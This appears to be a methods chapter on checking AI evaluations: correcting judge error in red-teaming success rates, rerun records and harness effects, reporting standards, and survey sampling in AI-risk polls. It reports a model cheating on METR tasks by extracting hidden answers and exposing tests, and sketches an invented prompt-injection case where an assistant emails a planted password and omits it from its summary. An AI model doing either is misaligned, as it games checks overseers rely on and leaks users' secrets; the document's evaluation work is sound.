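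Studies often define harm only through the judge they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging.

### From the measured rate to the true rate

Two error rates describe a judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly flags. Let α be the true success rate. Real successes then contribute TPR·α to the measured rate, and failures contribute FPR·(1 − α), so

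expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected ASR based on the judge's verdicts is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

With α at 0.5, those figures determine the error rates. An accuracy of 80% means that TPR − FPR is 0.6, and the expected ASR is half of TPR + FPR.

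| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. A report that gave only its accuracy would hide this.

Anyone who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

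For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.5, and for B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

The error rates have to come from responses that people have also labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With n judged responses, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

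[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Suppose the testers judged 1,000 responses from system B and people labelled 100 successes and 100 failures. The measured 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the corrected 50% has a margin of about 10 points. The wider margin better reflects the uncertainty, because the 3-point margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

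### The same responses under eight judges

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by applying eight judges to the same 2,080 stored responses. They sent 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using two attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds an optimised string of text to the request, while the other attack disables refusals inside the model. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses to the gradient attack by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 successes. The table shows the results for that attack under five of the judges.

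| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

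The human labels show little difference between the models, but someone using the HarmBench classifier could report that Llama 2 is more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and someone using OpenAI's service could report the opposite.

The stored responses let Wan and colleagues trace both errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service received only the response, and the mention of a bomb was apparently enough for it to flag a refusal.

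The cutoff for success also affects the attack success rate (ASR). Another GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5. The same scores give an ASR of 4.6% if 3 or more counts as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 does.

Large differences remained when the judge changed. With each of the eight judges, the attack that disables refusals had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the gradient attack. Comparisons between similar models depend more on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

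The human labels in Wan's study are also open to dispute, because they come from one person. That person counted a fake news response as a success only if it had a plausible harmful consequence, but counted a weapons or hacking response if it gave steps towards the goal. Under that rule, an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear is not a success. A stricter reader can relabel the responses, because the team released them. It would make sense to start with the 112 on which the eight judges split, since they contain 39 of the 48 successes. The judges agreed on the other 928, so their overall agreement looks high even though they disagreed about most of the successes.

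### When the correction fails

The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between systems and the analyst applies average rates to all of them. Across both models, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of 48 successes (a TPR of 56%) and wrongly flagged 6 of 992 failures (an FPR of 0.6%). Applying those rates to both models gives 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. This widens the gap from 2.5 points to 4.5, although the human labels put Llama 3 slightly ahead.

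Using separate error rates for each model fixes this. The classifier caught 17 of 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. With these separate rates, the formula returns 4.2% and 5.0%, as it must when people have labeled every response. In a real test, people would label only a sample, so the result would be approximate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with judges that marked answers to academic questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. A biology comparison that applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the same judge's values were 0.64 and 0.67, so sharing the error rates was less risky.

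Even for a single system, a small difference between TPR and FPR makes the corrected rate very sensitive to changes in the measured ASR, because the formula divides by that difference. If TPR is 0.55 and FPR is 0.45, a one-point change in the measured ASR moves the corrected rate by ten points. If TPR and FPR are equal, the verdicts carry no information about whether attacks succeeded, and the formula divides by zero.

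Low success rates are also hard to correct for judge error. Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 in its browser test, using a judge that misses almost no successes but may report some false ones. If the judge's false positive rate were 1%, the true success rate would be about 0.4%; if it were 0.1%, the true success rate would be about 1.3%. Finding no false positives among 300 labelled failures would show only that the false positive rate is probably below 1%, which is too imprecise to distinguish these cases. If the estimated false positive rate is higher than the reported success rate, the correction formula gives a negative success rate.

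The correction applies to single verdicts, so it does not directly fix a rate that counts a goal as achieved if any of many attempts succeeds. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 independent attempts per goal, a judge would report at least one success on about 63% of the goals that no attack had really achieved. To correct such a rate, people should read the flagged responses for each goal until they find a real success or have read them all.

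### How far to trust an automated judge

Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses, and the best agreed closely with the labels. JADES matched them on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. People had judged 73 of the 330 responses in the second set successful (22.1%). Mu's percentages imply that JADES flagged 77 (23.3%) and that the judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, flagged 85 (25.8%). The researchers behind JADES also introduced the first set, which may have favoured their method, but the second came from the developers of a competing judge.

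In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five attacks and found that automated judges did little better than chance. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on one model and 58% on another, both well below the 88% Mu had measured for the same classifier on the first of his two sets.

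Much of the gap probably comes from which responses people labelled. Schwinn's team labelled only those that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals, and then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless responses. The judge accuracies they report therefore describe difficult cases. A judge could do badly on these and still be right about most responses in an ordinary test, although difficult cases matter most when real successes are rare.

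The selection also limits the correction they can make. They multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. For system B in the earlier example, precision is 0.75 and the result is 45%, below the true 50%, because the calculation leaves out the successes the judge missed. The full version is

α = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × share of unflagged responses that are real successes

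For system B this is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. To use it, people have to label some of the unflagged responses too.

Schwinn and colleagues also report 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but dividing the counts gives the reverse. Either the counts or the percentages are swapped, so StrongREJECT's precision on this set is either 22% or 78%. They write that there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm, which favours 22%. A reader can check this in the labels they released.

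The case for automated judging is mostly practical. Human labellers can't feasibly score a test with 10,000 attempts per request, but a program can score every response by the same rule. If the testers freeze the judge's version and settings, others can repeat the scoring with little or no variation. Wan's team set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for their GPT-4o judges. Mu used 1.0, so some of his verdicts could change in a rerun.

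Neither repeating the scoring nor enlarging the test removes a systematic error. Adding more judges may not help much, because Schwinn's team found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The three people who labelled Mu's first set also agreed imperfectly, with an alpha of 0.82, and Wan and colleagues note that a labeller who can tell whether code would work may not recognise a false claim about an unfamiliar country. For a large test, it is probably best to have an automated judge score every response and people score a well-chosen sample.

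### The records to ask for

An outsider who wants to check the verdicts needs:

- the rubric, guideline or phrase list, word for word
- the judge's name, exact version, prompt, settings and cutoff
- every request and full response, with the judge's score and verdict
- a human-labelled sample of flagged and unflagged responses, broken down by target system and attack method
- each labeller's verdicts from before any discussion, with a measure of agreement, as for the coders of incidents

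The breakdown by attack method matters because some attacks produce text that confuses judges. Chouldechova and colleagues point to attacks that add strings of nonsense characters, which may lead the model to make up answers that a judge mistakes for real compliance. The attack then looks more effective than it is.

A simple random sample is inefficient when few attacks succeed. If 4% of responses are successes, a random sample of 200 will contain about eight, too few to estimate the true positive rate. It is better to label most of the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest, and to record what share of each group people labelled so that a checker can weight the results.

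### When the scoring rule matters more than the model

Sometimes people agree on what the judge observed but disagree on how to count it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other tasks, it included code in its submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

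METR published the result under three rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each row uses the same model and the same recorded attempts. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, so under a fixed rule, a new model's time horizon would have to double more than four times to produce as large a change. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours and reflects only the uncertainty under one rule, so readers can't tell from it how much the figure depends on the choice of rule.

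There is a reasonable argument for each rule. Counting cheating as failure helps a reader who wants to know how often the model does the task as instructed, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with finding a way to pass, which is a different skill from doing the work.

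METR published all three figures, so readers can choose the rule that fits their question and compare the result with others calculated the same way. The figures differ too much to support a precise claim, and METR considers none of them robust.

The two lower figures depend on how well METR detected cheating, because both rules count a task passed by unnoticed cheating as an ordinary success. METR's general page on the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to its analysis code and raw data. A reader can recalculate the three figures if the data include the GPT-5.6 Sol attempts, with a mark on each one that METR considered cheating. The reader would need the transcripts to check the marks.

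## Finding out whether an evaluation could be run again

An outsider can check a judge's verdicts against stored responses, but only a rerun can show whether the model would respond similarly again. Before paying for a rerun, a reader can check whether the testers described their procedure in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

### What a rerun needs

The table lists ten records that a second team needs to rerun an evaluation. The last column shows where each one belongs in the logs of Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, according to *inspect_ai.log*. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

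| Record | What can go wrong without it | Place in an Inspect log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The same name now refers to a newer model | `model`, `model_args` |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The second team tests a model with different instructions | `messages` in each sample |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Answers vary more, or the model thinks for less time | `model_generate_config` |
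| Tools and surrounding software | The model gains or loses an ability, such as memory | `plan`, `sandbox`, `packages` |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter's refusal looks like a lack of ability | No field of its own |
| Test-set version | The questions are easier, harder or corrected | `dataset`, `task_version` |
| Attempt budget | Extra tries raise the success rate | `epochs` |
| Time and token limits | An attempt that ran out of time looks like a failure | `config`, `config_updates` |
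| Failed and excluded runs | The two teams divide by different bases | `status`, `error`, `invalidated` |
| Code | A difference in scoring goes unnoticed | `revision` |

The same model name can refer to different versions over time. The nonprofit ARC Prize tests models on puzzles, and its *Results* has two entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model released in September 2026 scored 72.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a version labelled 1017, from 17 October, scored 78.1%. A team that asks for "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" in December and gets the newer version may wrongly conclude that the 72.9% score was too low.

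A change in the test can cause the same confusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example from a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI asked its o1 and o3 models to choose the one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave them the harder task of finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who knew only the name of the test could take o3's 44% as a failure to reproduce its 59%. OpenAI had also used an early version of the question set, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap.

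### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a model on the tasks. It presents each task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model still has access to. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

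ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

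| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The 62.7% score is from the maximum effort setting, and the 99.9% score is from the "high" setting. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points.

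Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had published an explanation based on GPT-5.6 Sol, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the older messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

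The Standard harness is suited to comparing models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measuring what a model can do with its developer's own features. Their scores are not directly comparable, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra's score on the Standard harness is 62.7%.

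A reader can avoid this mistake because ARC Prize labels each score with its harness and reasoning effort. Its testing policy links to the testing code and to example configurations that list a model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. ARC Prize also promises replays of individual games and an explanation whenever a reasoning level is missing from the results.

ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a reader cannot tell from the table whether chance explains why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize may have made an exception, but a reader would have to ask ARC Prize to find out.

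Outsiders cannot rerun the test behind the headline scores, because ARC Prize keeps the games in it private to stop developers from training on them. They can do only a rough check with the public games and the open code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones with the official harness, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

### What an evaluation log contains

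Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, even if the run crashes. UK AISI's *Log Files* advises readers to look first at the `status` field, which shows whether the run finished. The next part, `eval`, identifies the task, the questions, the model, the settings, the software packages and the version of the code. `plan` lists the steps of the agent software, `results` has the overall scores, and `stats` has the running times and token counts. The samples follow this header, with one record for each attempt at a task.

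A few less prominent fields can change how a reader interprets a score:

- `revision` identifies the code by its commit, a saved version with a unique label. It also has a flag for unsaved changes, and if the flag is on, the commit may differ from the code that ran.
- `config_updates` lists settings that someone changed during the run, such as a longer time limit, with the date and the person responsible.
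- `completed_samples` is lower than `total_samples` if some attempts crashed, so the reader needs to know which of the two the testers used as the base.
- `model_fallbacks` lists cases in which another model took over a request.

The lack of a field for safeguards matters for red-teaming. Testers can note them in the free-form `metadata`, but the format doesn't require it.

This specimen shows the record of one sample from an invented test. In the test, an assistant summarises an inbox where one email contains a planted instruction to send a password to an outside address.

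| Field | Invented entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, `epoch` | Inbox 17, attempt 3 | Which goal this is and how many tries it had |
| `input` | The user's request for a summary | Whether the task was realistic |
| `target` | The planted password | What the scoring script looked for |
| `messages`, `events` | System prompt, 14 messages and 5 tool calls, one of which emails the password | What the model did |
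| `output` | An accurate summary that leaves out the email it sent | Whether the final answer alone would mislead a judge |
| `scores` | Success, after a reviewer changed it from failure because the script missed a line break in the password | Who changed the verdict and why |
| `token_limit`, `token_limit_usage` | 50,000 allowed, 18,240 used | Whether the model ran short of tokens |
| `limit` | None | Whether a limit ended the attempt |
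| `error_retries` | One network failure, then a restart | Whether the restart gave the attacker an extra try |
| `invalidation` | None | Whether the testers withdrew the sample |

A reader who had only the overall score would miss the changed verdict and the restart. With all the records, the reader can follow UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* to turn the logs into a table with one row per sample, then recompute the score under different exclusions.

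A log's owner can still rewrite it. Inspect keeps the old value when someone edits a score through its own function, but this does not prevent direct edits to the file. For several major providers, the log also includes an identifier for each request, so a reader could ask the provider whether the request took place. In a release after 25 October 2026, UK AISI fixed a bug that made some truncated logs look empty, which is one reason to note the software version.

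Inspect is one of many evaluation tools, and their formats differ. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched a common format and public database called Every Eval Ever. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a score on a model's web page can link to the full record. Drupal, an open-source web publishing project, plans to use the format to record the versions of the model, harness, dataset, rubric and judge behind each result.

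Unrounded scores can help a reader work out how many questions a model answered correctly. EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* records a test of a Grok 2 model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, which an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, ran using version 0.3.87 of Inspect. The stored accuracy is 0.038461538461538464, or 1/26, so the model probably answered one question in 26 correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 19%. A score rounded to 3.8% would also have fitted 2 of 53.

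The format has had trouble with tests that involve several models. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of version 0.2.2, a reviewer asked how to submit such results and was told that support would come later. This affects many red-teaming tests, in which one model attacks, a second defends and a third judges.

### A reporting standard for dangerous capabilities

Most readers never see a log and have to rely on the developer's report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting one kind of evaluation, benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

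| Category | Criteria | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the source of the grading rules, and details of the graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
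| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, the evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

Not all of the 28 criteria apply to every evaluation. Three cover human graders and three cover automated ones, and which baseline criteria apply depends on whether the testers compared the model with people. An evaluation with one type of grader and a human baseline therefore has 23 applicable criteria.

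Under STREAM, a report partially satisfies a criterion if it includes every element on a list of minimum requirements. To satisfy the criterion fully, it must also include all or most of the elements on a second list, marked "full credit". Developers may withhold sensitive details if an independent third party vouches for those details.

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the group had helped write the standard with McCaslin. Counting both partial and full compliance, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

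The reports look better combined than any one does alone, because a criterion counts as met if a single evaluation in a single report meets it. By that count, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them in full. The total therefore shows what is possible more than what is usual.

All three developers used a version of the virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it, and Google gave confidence intervals, but none gave both. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

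No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question from a benchmark, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of results that would have led to a different conclusion. The missing elicitation details are the most serious obstacle to a rerun, because they include the prompts, tools, sampling and computing effort. The missing sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic described one such test as 33 questions on biological weapons, and a reader cannot tell whether answering them takes simple facts or detailed planning.

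These ratings involve judgement. For most evaluations, two analysts rated the report separately and then settled disagreements with the third, but only one analyst did the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The team sent its ratings to the companies for comment and published a reason for each, so readers can dispute individual ratings. The sample is also small and old, since Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. They have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

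A perfect STREAM score would not guarantee that anyone could rerun the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a result may depend on a model, software or questions that are private. Like AAPOR's disclosure rules, STREAM covers only the reporting, not the quality of the test.

### What a falling transparency score means

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more of what developers disclose, including their training data, their computing power and how their models are used. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers nevertheless describe the fall as a deterioration.

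New companies alone could cause a sizeable drop. If ten companies still averaged 58 and three newcomers averaged 20, the overall average would fall to 49. A reader can compare only the companies and indicators that appear in both editions to find out how much of the 18-point fall came from companies becoming less open. This requires each company's score on each indicator. Even if companies did become less open, that would not show that evaluation reports got worse, because the index covers so much else.

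### Why a rerun fails

A rerun may give a different result because a record is missing. If a report leaves out the reasoning effort, for instance, the second team has to guess it and can learn little about the original result from a mismatch. The original testers can fix this by releasing the setting.

If the developer has withdrawn the model, a second team may have every prompt, setting and line of code and still be unable to repeat the evaluation. This mainly affects models that run only on a company's servers. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, such as the Llama models in Wan and colleagues' comparison of judges, can keep using it. For hosted models, a dated name at least makes it easier to notice if a different version has been substituted. The example command in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, for instance, specifies the GPT-5.4 version of 5 March 2026 rather than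 just "GPT-5.4".

Even with the same model and complete records, outputs can vary from run to run. Suppose attacks on goal i succeed with probability pᵢ. If the results are independent, the number of successes in one run has a variance of

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For n goals with an average probability p, this is at most np(1 − p). The rates in two runs should therefore differ by no more than about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

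in 95% of cases. With an average of 30%, that is 13 percentage points for 100 goals and 4 points for 1,000. A rerun that gives 38% on 100 goals is compatible with an unchanged model, but one that gives 50% probably means that something changed.

Chance may explain much less than this. If attacks always succeed on 30 goals and never on the other 70, every rerun should give exactly 30%, and even 28% would suggest that something had changed. Readers can tell how much the outputs vary only if the original testers try each goal several times under the same settings and publish the separate results.

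### What stored outputs still allow

Even if nobody can rerun a test, a reader with the stored outputs can recompute its result. Suppose a developer reports that 60 of 400 attacks on a withdrawn model succeeded, a rate of 15%. According to the log, 40 of the failed attacks were crashes, and leaving them out gives 60 of 360, or 16.7%. A reviewer then reads the 60 successes and rejects 10 of them, which lowers the rate to 13.9%. METR got its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same kind of recalculation.

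Stored outputs can also reveal problems with the test itself. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend analysing logs to understand a model's behaviour and to assess evaluations. ARC Prize staff, for example, went through 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers two models that had scored below 1%. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, where it found that the model kept losing its earlier reasoning, which the scores alone could not have shown.

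Recomputation covers only the prompts that were sent, so it can't show how the withdrawn model would have handled a new attack or a different harness. It also requires complete outputs. ARC Prize's public harness trims long responses and reasoning before they reach the online scorecard, to keep each upload within 16 kilobytes. ARC Prize notes that the full responses stay in recordings on the tester's computer, so an outsider has to ask the tester for them.

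## Checking who answered a survey

Survey researchers choose whom to invite but not who answers, unlike red-teamers, who choose every prompt they send and can account for all of them in a good log. A headline percentage may therefore describe only a small and unusual part of the group it names. To check, a reader needs the number of people at each stage, from the whole population to those invited to those who answered the question.

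### From the population to the printed percentage

The table lists the steps and the record for each, with the deadlines that AAPOR sets.

| Step | Record | When researchers must disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Rules for who belongs to it | With the results |
| Sampling frame | Description of the list, its supplier and the people it misses | With the results |
| Invitations | Contact methods, payments and reminders | With the results |
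| Outcome of each invitation | Summary of who answered, refused or could not be reached | Within 30 days of a request |
| Responses | Number of completed questionnaires | With the results |
| Exclusions | Quality checks and discarded answers | With the results |
| People shown the question | Routing map | No separate item |
| People who answered it | Unweighted base | Within 30 days of a request, for subgroups |
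| Weighting | Variables and population figures used, or a statement that there were no weights | With the results |

A routing map shows the paths through a questionnaire and how many people took each one. Researchers with many questions often give each respondent only some of them, so few answers to a question need not mean that people refused to answer it. AAPOR's closest rule covers the number of people behind each subgroup estimate, but it is unclear whether people randomly assigned a particular question count as a subgroup. A well-known dispute about AI risk depended on the information in a routing map.

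### The "half of AI researchers" dispute

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 she invited 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. Of these, 162 answered a question about how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that their median answer was 10%. Campaigners and journalists turned this into the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

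The word "half" comes from the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If the median is 10%, at least half of the answers (here, at least 81 of 162) are 10% or higher, so the claim is correct for those 162 people.

A few answers can change a survey's median a lot, because people favour round numbers. On an older question in the same survey, about "extremely bad" outcomes, Grace reports a median of 5%, although 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two or three more people in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%.

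A third question asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, without mentioning control. The median answer was 5%, so no more than half of that group answered 10% or higher. It's odd that the narrower risk got the higher median, but Grace suggests this may be only because different people answered the two questions. The sample size supports this explanation, since the general question had 149 answers, and the shares answering at least 10% in two random groups of that size can differ by about 11 percentage points by chance.

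Critics of the claim pointed out that 162 is only 4% of the 4,271 people invited, and called this the response rate. The 4% is the product of two very different numbers:

738/4,271 × 162/738 = 17% × 22% = 4%

The 17% is the response rate. The 22% could mean that all 738 respondents saw the question and 576 skipped it, in which case the answers might come mostly from people with strong views. It could also mean that only about 170 saw it and nearly all of them answered. The three totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs a record of how many people saw the question to tell which happened.

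AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that each question went to a random subset of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them for most questions. That reply mainly describes the 2023 survey, but Grace's announcement of the 2022 survey also says that questions were "randomized between participants" to keep the survey to a reasonable length. Her post does not include a map of how respondents were routed through the questions, or the number of people who saw each one. She offered the data for download, so a reader can work out those numbers if the file distinguishes questions that a respondent skipped from questions they never saw.

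AI Impacts has published a full routing map for 2023. Excluding demographic, free-text and conditional questions, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question that year answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one. If people answered at similar rates in 2022, between 169 and 180 of them saw the question about control. The critics' 4% is therefore a misleading description of who declined to answer. Random routing makes an estimate less precise because fewer people see the question, but it doesn't favour one opinion over another.

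The 17% is still a real limitation. If 17% of those invited responded and half of them gave at least 10%, the share among all 4,271 could be anything from 9% to 91%, depending on what the others think. These extremes are unlikely, but a moderate bias would be enough to change the headline. Suppose people who see at least a 10% risk were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. If they make up half of the respondents, their share of the people invited is

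1/(1 + k)

The share is 40% if k = 1.5 and 33% if k = 2. A k of 2 would mean that about 26% of the concerned researchers and 13% of the rest responded, which a routing map cannot rule out.

### What a margin of error covers

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, published a defence of the claim in which he divided 50 by the square root of 162 and got an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points. His arithmetic is right, since the standard error for a share of 50% is 50/√n points, which is 3.9 when n is 162. But a margin of one standard error covers the true value only about two times in three. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 7.7 points, so the data fit a share anywhere from 42% to 58%, which is still consistent with "about half".

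The 7.7-point margin is sound for the survey's 738 respondents, because AI Impacts chose at random who would see the question, which makes the 162 answers close to a random sample of that group. (The margin is slightly too wide, since the 162 make up more than a fifth of the group. Allowing for this reduces it to 6.8 points.) The margin holds for all 4,271 people invited only if the decision to respond had nothing to do with opinions about risk, an assumption that the formula does not show. Extending the result to AI researchers in general also requires assuming that authors at two conferences fairly represent the profession.

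AAPOR distinguishes two kinds of sample by whether each person's chance of selection is known. In a probability sample, everyone on a known list has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the margin of error describes how far random selection could shift the result. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, for example by clicking a link, and nobody knows how likely each person was to be included. The margin-of-error formula doesn't apply to an opt-in sample because nobody was randomly selected. The AI Impacts survey is closer to a probability sample, since it tries to invite everyone on its list, but the people invited still choose whether to respond.

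*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) is an opt-in survey. Its organisers began with graduate students in mathematics at MIT, and the questionnaire then spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences and workshops. The paper warns readers not to treat the survey as rigorous data collection. Its response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

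A self-selected group can give very different answers from a list of invited researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general question about existential risk. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in 2023. The two groups also differed in background, and the Harvard organisers added a word to the question, offered ranges instead of a free answer and asked it more than two years later. A margin of error calculated from the size of the audience would not account for any of these differences.

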